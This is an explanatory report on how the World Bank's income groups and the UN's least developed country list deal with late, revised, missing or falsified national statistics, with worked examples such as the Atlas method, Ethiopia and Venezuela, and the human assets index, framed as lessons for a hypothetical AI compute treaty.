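# Late, revised and missing data in World Bank income groups and UN least developed country graduation, with lessons for AI tiers

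## How the two systems sort countries

The World Bank and the United Nations each sort countries by how poor or rich they are, and governments and aid agencies use the results to help decide which countries get money and trade rights. The World Bank, a development lender, places economies in four income groups every July: low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. The UN keeps a list of least developed countries (LDCs), which are poor states with severe structural obstacles to development, and a UN committee reviews every three years which of them should leave it. Both systems depend on national statistics that arrive late, change after publication and are sometimes missing, so each body needs rules for countries whose figures are in doubt. A treaty that gave states more duties as their computing power for artificial intelligence grew would need such rules too. No such treaty exists, but the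 two country systems have been running for decades.

| | World Bank income groups | UN list of LDCs |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Bank's data staff | The UN General Assembly, on the advice of 24 experts |
| How often | Every 1 July | Reviews every three years |
| Measures | Average income | Average income, health and education, exposure to shocks |
| Coverage | 218 economies in July 2026 | 43 countries in November 2026 |
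| When a move up takes effect | At once | After a preparatory period, normally three years |
| What a move up can cost | Tariff preferences and aid, under other bodies' rules | Duty-free exports, dedicated funds, low UN dues |

### The World Bank's measure of income

The Bank sorts economies by gross national income (GNI) per capita, which is what a country's residents earn at home and abroad, divided by the population. Gross domestic product (GDP) instead counts what an economy produces inside its borders. To get from GDP to GNI, statisticians subtract income that goes to non-residents, such as a foreign investor's profits, and add income that residents receive from abroad, such as wages from temporary work. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Handbook on the Least Developed Country Category* (2024) also counts the licence fees that foreign fishing fleets pay as income from abroad.

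Average income is a crude measure of development. Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* points out that it hides how income is distributed among residents and can miss informal work. Fantom and Serajuddin (2016), reviewing the system from inside the Bank in *The World Bank's Classification of Countries by Income*, still judged the measure reasonable because the figures are readily available and the ranking of countries agrees well with other indicators of development.

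GNI comes in local currency, and the Bank has to turn it into dollars. At the market exchange rate of a single year, a country would look suddenly poorer whenever its currency fell. The Bank therefore uses the Atlas method, which takes its name from an old Bank publication and averages the exchange rates of three years after correcting the two earlier ones for inflation. For year t the conversion factor A is:

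A(t) = [ e(t) + e(t−1) × R(t−1) + e(t−2) × R(t−2) ] ÷ 3

Here e is the average exchange rate in a given year, in units of local currency per dollar. R(t−n) is the growth of prices in the country between year t−n and year t, divided by the growth of international prices over the same years. The Bank measures domestic prices with the GDP deflator, a price index for everything an economy produces. For international prices it uses the SDR deflator, an index in dollar terms that averages the same kind of deflator, with weights, across five large economies: the United States, the euro area, China, Japan and the United Kingdom. SDRs, or special drawing rights, are the unit of account of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The Bank divides GNI by A, and then by the mid-year population, to get GNI per capita.

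The World Bank illustrates the method with an invented country whose currency falls from 3 to 4 to 5 units per dollar over three years. Domestic prices rise by 50 percent over the whole period and by 20 percent in the last year, while international prices rise by about 10 and 5 percent. Domestic prices therefore rise relative to international prices by factors of 1.36 and 1.15, and the conversion factor is (3 × 1.36 + 4 × 1.15 + 5) ÷ 3 = 4.56 units per dollar. With a GNI of 150 billion units and 15 million people, income per head is $2,194. The final year's market rate alone would give $2,000, and a plain average of the three rates would give $2,500.

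If the currency had fallen to 6 per dollar in the last year with prices unchanged, income per head at the market rate would have dropped by 17 percent, to $1,667. Because of the smoothing, the Atlas figure would have dropped by only 7 percent, to about $2,045.

Many economists would prefer purchasing power parities, conversion rates that reflect what money buys in each country. Fantom and Serajuddin agree that these compare incomes better, but the international programme that measures them does not produce a consistent annual series. Each new round of measurements would also have forced substantial revisions to the groups, which they consider a defect in a classification. The Bank's choice of currency conversion therefore depends partly on how much revision its users can tolerate.

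### Thresholds that move every year

Our World in Data reports that, from July 2026, an economy is low income at $1,175 per person or less, lower-middle income up to $4,635, upper-middle income up to $14,375 and high income above that. According to Fantom and Serajuddin, the lowest line matches an old World Bank rule on when local contractors could get preference in bidding for construction work, and the highest goes back to a 1989 paper for the Bank's Board, which put it at $6,000 in 1987 prices. Incomes show no natural break at any of the three lines. Two countries on either side of a line can be nearly identical, and a small data error can put them in different groups.

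Each year the Bank adjusts the thresholds by the SDR deflator to keep them constant in real terms. The deflator is in dollars, so exchange rates affect it as well as prices, and the thresholds can fall. The table in the World Bank's *FY26 Updated Country Income Classification for Analytical Purposes* (2025) shows the low-income threshold falling from $1,145 to $1,135 between July 2024 and July 2025, and the high-income threshold from $14,005 to $13,935, although the accompanying text describes a rise. A year later, both were above their July 2024 levels.

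When a threshold rises, a country can drop to a lower group even if its income stays the same. Samoa entered the upper-middle group in July 2025 with an income of $4,650, which was $155 above the threshold. The same income would have been only $15 above the July 2026 threshold. An economy changes group automatically as soon as its income figure passes a threshold, with no settling period. The Bank rounds incomes to end in 0 and thresholds to end in 5, so no country can land exactly on a threshold.

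### The list of least developed countries

The UN General Assembly created the LDC category in 1971 with 25 countries and later added 28 more. Leaving the category is called graduation. On 24 November 2026, Laos became the ninth country to graduate. The World Trade Organization (WTO, 2026) counted 43 countries still on the list, 13 of them on the path to graduation.

The Committee for Development Policy (CDP) does the reviewing. Its 24 members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent governments. The committee recommends a graduation, the UN's Economic and Social Council endorses it, and the General Assembly takes note of it and sets the date. The CDP applies three criteria:

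- GNI per capita measures the resources available to a country. The CDP uses the Atlas method, as the World Bank does, but takes a three-year average of the results.
- The human assets index (HAI) scores health and education from 0 to 100, and a higher score is better. It combines child mortality, stunting, maternal mortality, completion of lower secondary school, adult literacy, and the balance between girls and boys in school completion.
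- The economic and environmental vulnerability index (EVI) scores exposure to shocks, and a lower score is better. Its eight indicators include dependence on farming, remoteness, unstable exports, and the shares of people living in drylands or on low-lying coasts.

A country normally has to meet two of the three graduation thresholds at two reviews in a row. A country whose income is high and sustainable enough can qualify on that criterion alone. The CDP derives the income thresholds from the World Bank's low-income lines. At the 2024 review it averaged three years of those lines to get $1,088, the threshold for joining the list. It added 20 percent to get $1,306, the threshold for leaving, and tripled that to get $3,918, the level at which income alone is enough.

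The two systems classify some countries differently because the UN also counts obstacles to development that higher income does not remove. As of April 2024, the World Bank classified 20 of the UN's 45 least developed countries as lower-middle-income and one as upper-middle-income.

The larger difference is that the UN system leaves room for judgement. Even when a country meets the thresholds for leaving the list, the CDP also considers assessments from other UN bodies, hears the government, and can put off its recommendation if it doubts that the progress will last. A government must agree before its country joins the list, but it cannot veto its country's removal.

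### What a country gains or loses by moving

The income group matters less inside the World Bank than outsiders often assume, because lending depends on separate income lines and on creditworthiness. In the fiscal year that began in July 2015, 77 countries could borrow from the International Development Association, the Bank's arm for its poorest members, and Fantom and Serajuddin found that only 30 of them were low income. The high-income line does have one direct effect: since fiscal year 2019, the Bank has charged more for loans to countries that have been above it for more than two consecutive years.

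Other organisations attach more consequences to the income groups, and the UN Committee for Development Policy lists several of these rules in its handbook. A country stops being eligible for official development assistance, the standard international category of aid, after three consecutive years above the high-income threshold. Canada and the European Union withdraw their general tariff preferences from countries that have been upper-middle income for a number of years. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria also uses the upper-middle-income line, along with each country's disease burden, to decide eligibility. Waiting periods limit the damage from one bad figure but give little protection against an error that lasts.

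For an LDC, graduation can be far more expensive. Bangladesh and Nepal sell to Europe free of duties and quotas because they are LDCs. When Bangladesh asked to postpone its graduation, it projected export losses of $17.5 billion a year, according to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Graduates also lose access to new money from the Least Developed Countries Fund, which by February 2024 had granted nearly $2 billion to 408 climate projects and programmes. Their UN dues can rise because they lose the LDC cap of 0.01 percent of the regular budget, and for most the discount on peacekeeping costs falls from 90 to 80 percent. Some of this support continues for a while. For example, WTO members have agreed to give graduates three years to adjust to trade rules.

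A country's graduation can be postponed even when its scores clearly qualify. Bangladesh passed all three criteria by wide margins. The consultancy LightCastle Partners (2026) lists its income as $2,921 against a threshold that had by then reached $1,346, its HAI as 79.4 against a minimum of 66, and its EVI as 23.7 against a ceiling of 32. Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the General Assembly nevertheless moved Bangladesh's graduation from that November to November 2029, citing economic uncertainty and external shocks, and gave Nepal three more years as well.

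Some governments would rather forgo the support than accept the label. Zimbabwe met the conditions for joining the list at five reviews between 2006 and 2018 and objected each time. In the Bank's system, some governments have made moving up to the next income group a national target.

### Where the figures come from and how they fail

GNI per capita depends on three inputs, any of which can change after a decision. National accounts provide the income and the domestic price index, population estimates provide the number of people to divide by, and exchange rates convert the income into dollars. The World Bank and the UN obtain these inputs in different ways.

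| Input | Who supplies the World Bank | Who supplies the UN committee |
|---|---|---|
| National accounts | The Bank's country economists, from national sources; for high-income economies, the OECD and Eurostat | The UN Statistics Division |
| Population | The Bank's demographers, largely from UN estimates | The UN Population Division |
| Exchange rates | The IMF | The IMF or other suitable sources |

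Both systems rely on much the same national data, so a weak census or an understaffed statistical office can affect both at once. The Bank makes an exception when a country's official exchange rate bears little relation to the rates at which people actually trade. Its staff then substitute their own estimate, which they do for only a few countries.

Population affects income per person as much as national income does. In the Bank's hypothetical country, raising national income by a tenth lifts income per person from $2,194 to about $2,414. Cutting the population by a tenth instead lifts it to about $2,438, with national income unchanged.

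Figures can fail in four ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

A late figure may be accurate for its reference period, the year or years it describes, but no longer fit the country at the time of the decision. Every figure in both systems is late to some degree. For example, the CDP used maternal mortality estimates for 2020 at its 2024 review.

A revised figure replaces one already published for the same reference period. Revisions can follow a new census or a rebasing, which rebuilds the national accounts on a newer base year and wider sources. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that a rebasing raised the estimated size of Jordan's economy by nearly 10 percent, and that a census lowered Togo's estimated population by 11.7 percent. Statisticians made the earlier estimates in good faith, and nobody could have known beforehand how large the revisions would be.

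The World Bank can leave a country unclassified when its income figure is unavailable or unsettled. Ethiopia was temporarily unclassified in the fiscal year that began in July 2025, according to Trinity College Dublin's *World Bank Group Classified Low and Lower-Middle Income Countries FY 26*. In the early decades of the LDC list, the UN committee could not at first decide whether Angola, Liberia and several other countries were eligible because it lacked corroborating data. It found them eligible once the data arrived.

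The fourth failure is a deliberately falsified figure. A government has a reason to understate income if it wants to keep its trade preferences, and to overstate it if it has promised voters a higher income group. Waiting helps with late and revised figures because better numbers tend to follow, but a government that has falsified its accounts has no reason to publish a correction. The only remedy is for someone else to check. At the Bank, regional chief economists review the income estimates and the data group's managers approve the thresholds, which Fantom and Serajuddin describe as separating the collection of data from their use. This guards against pressure within the Bank, but most of the raw numbers still come from the countries.

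### How old a figure is when it counts

Even when nothing goes wrong, there is a data lag between the period a figure describes and the date someone uses it. The table follows 2025 income through the World Bank's calendar, measuring the lag from the middle of 2025 because the figure covers the whole year.

| Date | Event | Age of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| January to December 2025 | Residents earn the income | – |
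| Around March 2026 | Country economists send in their estimates | About 8 months |
| 1 July 2026 | The Bank assigns the groups | 12 months |
| 30 June 2027 | Last day on which the groups apply | 24 months |

An aid agency that consults the list is therefore using an income figure between 12 and 24 months old. Some of the inputs are older, because the Atlas factor for 2025 includes exchange rates from 2023 and 2024. The Bank keeps the groups fixed for the whole year, even if it revises the estimates.

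The UN's lag is longer. The CDP's March 2024 review used average income for 2020 to 2022, a period whose midpoint was 32 months earlier. The next review is due in 2027.

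## The World Bank's written rules for late, revised and missing figures

World Bank staff estimate any national accounts figures a country has not yet published, assign the income groups on 1 July and leave them unchanged for a year. When they cannot settle on a usable figure, they leave the country unclassified.

### The annual procedure

The Bank's fiscal year runs from July to June and takes the number of the year in which it ends. Fiscal year 2026, for example, began in July 2025 and used incomes from 2024. Fantom and Serajuddin describe how the staff get from national figures to income groups:

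1. Around March, the economist assigned to each borrowing country takes the previous year's national accounts from national sources and sends the totals to the Bank's data group.
2. A demographer in the data group estimates the population, starting from UN figures that come out every two years. Where necessary, the demographer adjusts them to count residents rather than everyone present in the country, because GNI is the income of residents.
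3. The data group works out GNI per capita in dollars and sends the results to the regional chief economists for review.
4. Before the end of June, the data group sends the income figures and the coming year's lending thresholds to the Bank's Board of Executive Directors.
5. The Bank publishes the income groups on 1 July, or as close to it as practical.

In March, many statistical offices are still working on the accounts for the previous year. The World Bank still assigns an income group to a country whose statistics are late, but it uses a rougher figure. The World Bank's *Understanding country income* (2025) describes the figures used for the groups as the best available and warns that they may change as countries publish improved final estimates.

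Country economists also have to clear the estimates. The World Bank's *FY27 Updated Country Income Classification for Analytical Purposes* (2026) records that they did so for the July 2026 groups, as the previous year's note did for July 2025. Their clearance is not an independent check, because largely the same people supply the estimates, but it gives the staff who know a country's statistics best a chance to catch an error before the Bank relies on it for a year.

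### How the freeze works

Fantom and Serajuddin give "consistency for users" as the reason for freezing the groups until the following July. The Bank can still update the income figures in its databases during the freeze, so a country's latest income can be on one side of a threshold while its group is still the one on the other side.

The freeze can block even a small revision from changing a country's group. In July 2025, Viet Nam's income figure was $4,490, and the upper-middle group began at $4,496. Raising the figure by one rounding step, to $4,500, would have been enough to put Viet Nam in that group, but under the freeze no revision could move it for the next twelve months. The Bank raised Viet Nam to the upper-middle group in July 2026, on an income of $4,970.

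A government also cannot change its group during the year by disputing it. *Museveni Says Uganda Is Middle-Income, the World Bank Says Not Yet* (Diarra, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Uganda's president was saying his country was middle-income. The Bank's July list had Uganda as low income, about $56 short of the next group. The Bank could move it up in July 2027 at the earliest.

### Whether the Bank rewrites past groups

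The freeze covers only the current fiscal year, so it does not settle whether the Bank may later correct a country's group for an earlier year, such as 2019. The published history suggests that the Bank does not revise past groups.

Ethiopia and Venezuela, both once unclassified, had income groups again by July 2026, but the World Bank had not filled in the years they missed. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), which reproduces the Bank's records as of that month, still shows no group for Ethiopia's 2024 income or for Venezuela's income from 2021 to 2024.

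Old reversals also remain in the Bank's historical file. Fantom and Serajuddin used it to find 12 countries that left a group and returned within three years between fiscal years 2002 and 2016. Mauritania, for example, moved up to lower-middle income in July 2011, down in July 2012 and up again in July 2013. If the Bank recalculated old groups from revised figures, some of these reversals would probably have disappeared. The reversals are weaker evidence than the gaps for Ethiopia and Venezuela, because some reflect real shocks that no revision would remove.

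The Bank's published group averages change retrospectively because its main database, World Development Indicators, applies the current groups to all past years. When Viet Nam became upper-middle income in 2026, its figures for the 1990s therefore moved from the lower-middle average to the upper-middle one. Fantom and Serajuddin admit that this occasionally confuses users, but they doubt there is a workable alternative. Anyone who wants to know which group a country belonged to in a given past year has to use the historical file.

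### When there is no usable figure

The Bank can often assign a country to an income group without a precise income figure. Fantom and Serajuddin report that the staff estimate at least a range for every country, which is enough if the whole range falls inside one group but not if it crosses a threshold. North Korea does not publish regular national accounts, yet the World Bank listed it as low income in fiscal year 2026, presumably based on such an estimate.

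Some countries have national accounts but more than one exchange rate, such as an official rate and a parallel rate at which people trade currency outside official channels. The Bank's written rule for these countries is to use a composite of the rates if it has the necessary data.

The weights in the composite exchange rate can determine a country's income group. Suppose a country's income per person is 60,000 units of local currency, the official rate is 50 units to the dollar and the parallel rate is 105. For simplicity, this example uses one year's rates instead of the three-year Atlas average.

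| Weight on the parallel rate | Units per dollar | Income per person | Group in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | $1,200 | Lower-middle |
| 10 percent | 55.5 | $1,081 | Low |
| 50 percent | 77.5 | $774 | Low |
| 100 percent | 105 | $571 | Low |

The staff therefore need to know roughly how much money is exchanged at each rate, which is hard to measure in a parallel market. If they cannot find a defensible rate, or have no national accounts to convert, they can leave the country unclassified. The Bank's notes on the two recent cases give a reason for each, but they don't set a numerical threshold for how doubtful a figure must be before the staff leave a country unclassified.

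### Venezuela

Venezuela was an upper-middle-income country until fiscal year 2021. The Bank then left it unclassified for five fiscal years because data were unavailable. (Our World in Data dates the start of the gap a year later than the Bank's note.) The Bank classified Venezuela again in July 2026, as a lower-middle-income country, according to El Carabobeño's *Venezuela reaparece en el Banco Mundial como país de ingreso medio bajo* (2026).

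Venezuela had thus dropped to a lower income group while it was unclassified, and the Bank's record does not show in which year. Its last known group would have become a less reliable guide to its income the longer the gap lasted. Venezuela kept a lending category despite the gap. In fiscal year 2026 the Bank still listed it under the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), its arm for more creditworthy borrowers.

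### Ethiopia

The World Bank left Ethiopia out of its income classification because of problems with the country's exchange rate. It was Ethiopia's first absence since the Bank's national income data began in 1987. For several years the country's currency, the birr, had traded on an active parallel market, where a dollar cost far more than it did officially. *WB Ethiopia office points to incongruences in parallel and official forex rates* (Getachew, 2025) reports that the gap between the two rates had exceeded 100 percent before July 2024, when the government let the market set the official rate. The Bank's Ethiopia office told Getachew that using the old official rate could be misleading and that the Bank needed more time to determine a suitable one.

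The float did not solve the problem at once, because the Atlas method uses three years of exchange rates. The conversion factor for 2024 draws on rates from 2022 to 2024, and about 30 of those 36 months came before the float. The World Bank also reports that a gap of around 15 percent between the two rates has persisted since the float, with occasional spikes.

Some people in Ethiopia took the country's missing income group as a judgment on its economy. One economist told Capital Ethiopia (2025) that it reflected short-term instability caused by reforms and external debt. The Bank had given a narrower, statistical reason, but a lender or investor cannot tell from the word "unclassified" which explanation is right.

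Although Ethiopia had no official income group, the Bank limited the consequences by advising others to keep treating it as they had before. Endale (2025), in *Ethiopia's income status 'unclassified' in 2025 debt report*, quotes the Bank as saying in December 2025 that the terms of its own financing for Ethiopia had not changed, and that agencies that used the income groups to set access to their own funds should still consider Ethiopia a low-income country.

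The Bank classified Ethiopia as low income again in its July 2026 update, which the American College of Gastroenterology's *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026) reproduces. The Bank does not appear to have made an exception to the freeze by restoring the group in the middle of the fiscal year. Ethiopia was still unclassified in December 2025, and the history published in July 2026 has no group for it in fiscal year 2026. Even in July 2026, the conversion factor for 2025 included about 18 months from before the float, so the Bank had to settle on a rate for that period before it could restore the group.

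Other organisations that use the groups had to decide how to handle the gaps. Trinity College Dublin used Ethiopia's earlier classification to keep it on a list of poorer countries. The Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Glasgow's *Low/Lower-Middle Income Economy Countries* (2025) also counted Ethiopia as low income, but omitted Venezuela, which the Bank placed in one of the listed groups seven months later. The US pharmacy-education accreditor ACPE uses the income groups to sort countries into three tiers of its own. Its *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026) gives Ethiopia and Venezuela neither an income group nor a tier.

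### Delays that users add

Income groups can also be out of date by the time someone applies them. The title of ACPE's list says July 2026, but the list contains the groups that the Bank assigned in July 2025. It shows Viet Nam, Jordan, Sri Lanka and the Philippines as lower-middle income even though the Bank had moved them up. If ACPE keeps the list for a year, the 2024 incomes behind it will be about three years old by the end.

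Other users delay on purpose to see whether a country's new income level lasts. The Bank does this with its surcharge on IBRD loans to high-income countries, which starts only after a country has been high-income for more than two years. Costa Rica crossed the high-income threshold in July 2025 on its 2024 income and stayed above it in July 2026. On a plain reading of the rule, its surcharge could begin in July 2027 at the earliest, three years after the middle of the year in which it earned that income.

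The income line for cheap loans from the International Development Association (IDA) was $1,215 in fiscal year 2016, compared with $1,045 for the low-income group. Fantom and Serajuddin describe creditworthiness as the major determinant of eligibility, so a country well above the line can still qualify. Guyana was still on the IDA list in fiscal year 2026, when it was a high-income country.

Income groups change only on 1 July, but according to the World Bank, a country's lending category can change at any time of year. Fantom and Serajuddin add that the lending rules, unlike the income groups, have a three-year settling period. A single bad income figure can therefore put a country in the wrong income group immediately, but is much less likely to change the loans the country can get.

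The US Trade Act of 1974 provides for the president to remove countries that the Bank classifies as high income from the general scheme of reduced tariffs for developing countries. The European and Canadian schemes remove countries at a lower income level, but only after several years.

Rules that require consecutive years can also prolong the effect of an error. If a country has been above a threshold for two years and a mistaken figure puts it below in the third, the count starts again, and the country may keep a benefit for several years longer than it should.

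### Whether the freeze is worth its cost

The main argument for the freeze is predictability. An aid agency can set its budget knowing which countries will qualify for the next twelve months, and an exporter can anticipate a possible tariff change. Users inside and outside the Bank already complain to its staff that countries change group too often. Without a freeze there would be more changes, especially for countries as close to a threshold as Viet Nam was.

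A common date also treats countries more equally. Some statistical offices revise their figures several times a year and others once in a decade, so if every revision counted, the countries with the most active offices would change group most often. The treatment is still not fully equal, because the figures available on 1 July are much firmer for some countries than for others. A fixed date also means the Bank does not have to reopen a decision whenever a government produces a more favourable number.

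The drawback is that the Bank may keep a country in a group for up to a year even when it knows the group is wrong. The error can be large. In 2010, Ghana raised its estimate of 2006 GDP by around 60 percent. Governments also gain some control over when their country changes group. A government that expects a revision to push its country into a higher group, and does not want to move, can publish in August instead of May and keep the old group for most of another year.

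Corrections held back until July can also make an economy appear to have changed more than it did. Cabo Verde's income per person rose 16.8 percent in the July 2025 update, largely because the UN had lowered its population estimate.

On balance, the freeze looks like a reasonable trade-off for national income, because it usually causes only a small part of the total delay. Togo held a census in 2022, but the results did not change its income group until July 2026. The freeze accounts for at most one of those four years. The rest was spent producing the results and adding them to the Bank's estimates, and allowing mid-year changes would not have shortened that work.

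The freeze makes it riskier to classify a country on a doubtful figure, since a wrong group would stand for a year. This strengthens the case for leaving a country such as Ethiopia unclassified while the staff work on its exchange rate. The Bank's advice to treat Ethiopia as low income also made the delay less of a problem for users. Advice to keep using the previous group would have misled users about Venezuela, whose income group had changed by the time the Bank classified it again.

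### What Fantom and Serajuddin proposed

Fantom and Serajuddin mainly suggested replacing the SDR deflator, a price index drawn from several large economies, with an index of US prices, which the Bank had used until the early 1980s to update its lending thresholds. They did not propose ending the freeze.

They argued that the SDR deflator in effect fixes the thresholds in SDRs and then converts them to dollars, so a stronger dollar can lower the thresholds even while prices are rising almost everywhere. They compared 12 possible deflators by how many countries each would have moved between groups. Some would have moved more than 10 in a single year. The US index was among the steadiest, and it suited incomes expressed in dollars. They would have used it in the Atlas method too.

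The Bank has not adopted the proposal, and its July 2026 note still uses the SDR deflator. A stronger dollar also caused the thresholds to fall in July 2025, the problem Fantom and Serajuddin had described.

They also set out several ways to redraw the thresholds. One was to align the low-income line with the higher IDA line, which would have ended a common confusion between the two. Another was to divide countries into four groups of about equal size, with thresholds at around $2,000, $7,000 and $21,000, and adjust those for inflation from then on. They warned that a new method would reclassify countries whose economies had not changed, and suggested running both systems side by side for a few years. The Bank has kept the old thresholds.

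Of the options Fantom and Serajuddin considered, a buffer around each threshold would have done the most to limit the effect of bad data. A country would change group only after three years above the line, after passing it by a set percentage, or under some combination of the two. Fantom and Serajuddin recognized that a buffer would give early warning of a change but also delay it, and they did not firmly recommend it.

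The Bank still has no such buffer. In July 2026 it moved Sri Lanka up on an income only $35 above the line, though the previous year's figure was well below it. The Bank moved Latvia up to high income in July 2010, back down in July 2011 and up again in July 2013. With a three-year rule as a buffer, Latvia would have moved up only once, in July 2015.

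## The UN committee's written rules for late, revised and missing figures

The UN Committee for Development Policy (CDP) has a buffer that the World Bank lacks. To leave the list of least developed countries (LDCs), a country must pass tougher thresholds than those for joining, at two reviews three years apart. It then has several years to prepare. The committee scores every developing country at every review and has no equivalent of the Bank's "unclassified" status. If there is no recent measurement, it uses an older figure, a substitute source or a statistical model's estimate.

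### Choosing indicators that every country has

The UN Committee for Development Policy deals with much of the missing-data problem when it picks its indicators. Its handbook sets out four principles for revising the criteria, one of which is to use only high-quality indicators that cover all developing countries and that suppliers update often enough. The data must also be available internationally, so that countries' scores are comparable.

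Waiting for full coverage can delay a better measure for years. The UN Committee for Development Policy had long been unhappy with its indicator of secondary school enrolment, which ignores pupils who drop out and relies on administrative records of doubtful quality. The committee kept the indicator in *The comprehensive review of the LDC criteria* (2020), noting that few data were available on better measures. *Review of the least developed country criteria* (2023) records that the committee then replaced enrolment with completion of lower secondary school. By then UNESCO, the UN's education agency, was publishing completion rates for most developing countries. The measure of export concentration still leaves out services for lack of suitable data, which is a large omission for an island that depends on tourism.

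The committee has been just as cautious about currency conversion. Like Fantom and Serajuddin, it prefers purchasing power parities in principle, but in 2020 it rejected them because a new round of price measurements could bring large revisions. By 2023 it was less worried about such revisions. It agreed to consider switching when the World Bank does so for its income groups, and until then to look closely at incomes in purchasing power terms before recommending that a country graduate.

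The committee accepts incomplete data only for indicators that do not automatically determine a result. In 2020 it introduced supplementary indicators on topics such as inequality, conflict and governance. These have no thresholds and need data for most LDCs rather than all.

### How old each figure may be

The handbook gives each indicator its own data window. The table shows the windows at the March 2024 review for income and for the human assets index (HAI), the committee's score for health and education.

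| Figure | Years used in March 2024 | If the usual source has no figure |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | Average of 2020, 2021 and 2022 | The UN's database covers every member state |
| Child mortality | 2022 | The source estimates it with a model |
| Stunting | 2022 | Estimate from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre |
| Maternal mortality | 2020 | The source estimates it with a model |
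| Lower secondary completion, and its gender balance | Latest value from 2019 to 2023 | An older value or another official source |
| Adult literacy | Latest value from 2018 to 2022 | An older value or another official source |

A country's HAI therefore combines data from different years. In March 2024, the child mortality figure was about two years old, the maternal mortality figure was between three and four years old, and the literacy rate could date from 2018 or earlier.

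The economic and environmental vulnerability index (EVI) uses much longer windows for some of its indicators, because it measures how unstable a country's conditions are over time. The 2024 review measured the instability of exports over 2003 to 2022 and averaged the number of disaster victims over 2008 to 2022. For the share of people living in drylands, it used 30 years of climate data. The coastal population dataset that the handbook cites has estimates for 1990, 2000 and 2015, so the newest was almost nine years old. That matters less than it would for income, because the coastal indicator changes slowly.

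Averaging three years of income reduces the effect of an error in a single year. If a statistical office overstates one year's income by 15 percent, the average rises by about 5 percent. But an outdated census or base year usually distorts all three years, so averaging doesn't reduce the error. The average also understates the current income of a fast-growing country. If income grows 10 percent a year, the average is about 9 percent below the latest year's figure.

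### When the committee had no data

The cases in which missing data prevented a decision on entry all occurred between 1975 and 1991. The committee's predecessor, the Committee for Development Planning, then assessed particular countries when the UN's Economic and Social Council or the General Assembly asked it to, rather than reviewing all countries systematically. The undecided cases were Angola, Kiribati, Liberia, Sao Tome and Principe, and Tuvalu.

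All five later joined the list: Sao Tome and Principe in 1982, Kiribati and Tuvalu in 1986, Liberia in 1990 and Angola in 1994. Until then, the lack of data counted against them, because unlisted countries do not get the support that comes with listing. Very poor countries often have weak statistical offices, so requiring corroboration was likely to exclude some of the countries the list was meant to help.

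The committee no longer has such gaps in its income data, because the UN Statistics Division's database has a figure for every member state. The 2024 review included an income for Venezuela, although the World Bank left the country unclassified for all three years that the average covers. The UN figure allowed the committee to complete its comparison of countries, but it presumably contains a good deal of estimation and can't be more reliable than the information behind it.

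### How models fill the gaps

For health and education, the committee takes its figures from UN agencies and their partners, which use statistical models to turn scattered measurements into a complete set. The handbook describes how they do this for each indicator:

- **Child mortality.** LDCs generally lack complete registers of births and deaths. An inter-agency group instead relies mainly on censuses and on surveys that ask women about the survival of their children. It fits a model to all the estimates it considers good enough.
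- **Stunting.** Household surveys measure children's height, but they take place at irregular intervals. UNICEF, the World Health Organization and the World Bank use a model to estimate the rate in every country for the same year.
- **Maternal mortality.** Where data are missing, the model also uses GDP per person, the fertility rate and the share of births with a skilled attendant.
- **School completion.** A UNESCO team works out past completion rates from the schooling that people of different ages report in censuses and surveys, and then models the trend.
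- **Literacy.** Some countries test people briefly, some ask them whether they can read and write, and some infer literacy from years of schooling. UNESCO occasionally projects the current rate from earlier ones.

These methods put countries on a common year and limit the influence of one unusual survey. Without them, the committee would have to compare a 2015 survey in one country with a 2022 survey in another, or leave some countries out.

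A modelled figure can look more recent than the data behind it. If a country's last survey was in 2017, its stunting rate for 2022 is largely a continuation of an earlier trend. A war or drought in 2020 might not affect the estimate until there is another survey. The "2022" in the committee's table is the year the estimate refers to, which may be several years after the last measurement.

A model can also make an unusual country look typical. Suppose a country has much worse maternity care than others at its income level, and nobody has counted its maternal deaths. A model that relies on GDP per person will tend to predict a death rate close to that of countries with similar incomes. That estimate will be too low, which will make the country's HAI too high.

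Using GDP also makes the three criteria less independent. If a country rebases its national accounts and its GDP rises, its income score improves directly. The modelled maternal mortality rate may fall, which would raise the HAI. If the rebasing adds mostly services, farming's share of the economy also falls, which lowers the EVI. A single revision could therefore bring a country closer to graduation on all three criteria without any change in people's lives.

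### Working out a human assets index

The HAI combines six indicators in different units, so the committee first converts each of them to a score from 0 to 100. It sets a lower and an upper bound for each indicator and measures how far a country is between them. For an indicator such as literacy, where higher is better, the formula is:

score = 100 × (value − lower bound) ÷ (upper bound − lower bound)

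For mortality and stunting, where higher is worse, the committee subtracts the value from the upper bound instead. Any value outside the bounds counts as the nearest bound. The HAI is the plain average of the six scores, so each indicator has a weight of one sixth.

The handbook includes a worked calculation for Cambodia at the 2024 review. The last column below, derived from the bounds, shows how large an error in each indicator would change a country's HAI by one point.

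| Indicator | Bounds | Cambodia | Score | Error worth one HAI point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child deaths per 1,000 births | 10 to 175 | 23.7 | 91.7 | 9.9 deaths |
| Stunting | 2.5% to 52.5% | 22.3% | 60.4 | 3 percentage points |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 5 to 1,200 | 218 | 82.2 | 72 deaths |
| Lower secondary completion | 10% to 100% | 58.6% | 54.0 | 5.4 percentage points |
| Adult literacy | 25% to 100% | 83.8% | 78.4 | 4.5 percentage points |
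| Girls completing per boy completing | 0.4 to 1 | 1.2, counted as 1 | 100.0 | 0.036 |

The six scores average 77.8. If Cambodia's true literacy rate were 5 percentage points lower, at 78.8 percent, its literacy score would drop by 6.7 points and its HAI by 1.1, to 76.7. Cambodia would still be far above the graduation threshold of 66.

The same error would matter much more in a country near the threshold. At the 2024 review, Uganda scored 66.3 on human assets, Senegal 66.7, Rwanda 66.8 and Djibouti 66.9. All four met the criteria for graduation, and none would have without passing on human assets. If any of these countries had overstated literacy by 5 percentage points, that alone would have been enough to explain its pass. Such an error is quite possible where a census just asks people whether they can read.

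Timor-Leste was just below the threshold, at 65.6. It had already passed the income test, so it would have met the criteria if its literacy rate had been about 2 points higher. Haiti (64.8) and Mauritania (64.5) were in a similar position.

The HAI, the part of the system that relies most on modelled health and education figures, was decisive in 2024 because all fifteen countries that met the graduation criteria passed on human assets. Four of them passed on all three criteria, seven on human assets and income, and four on human assets and vulnerability.

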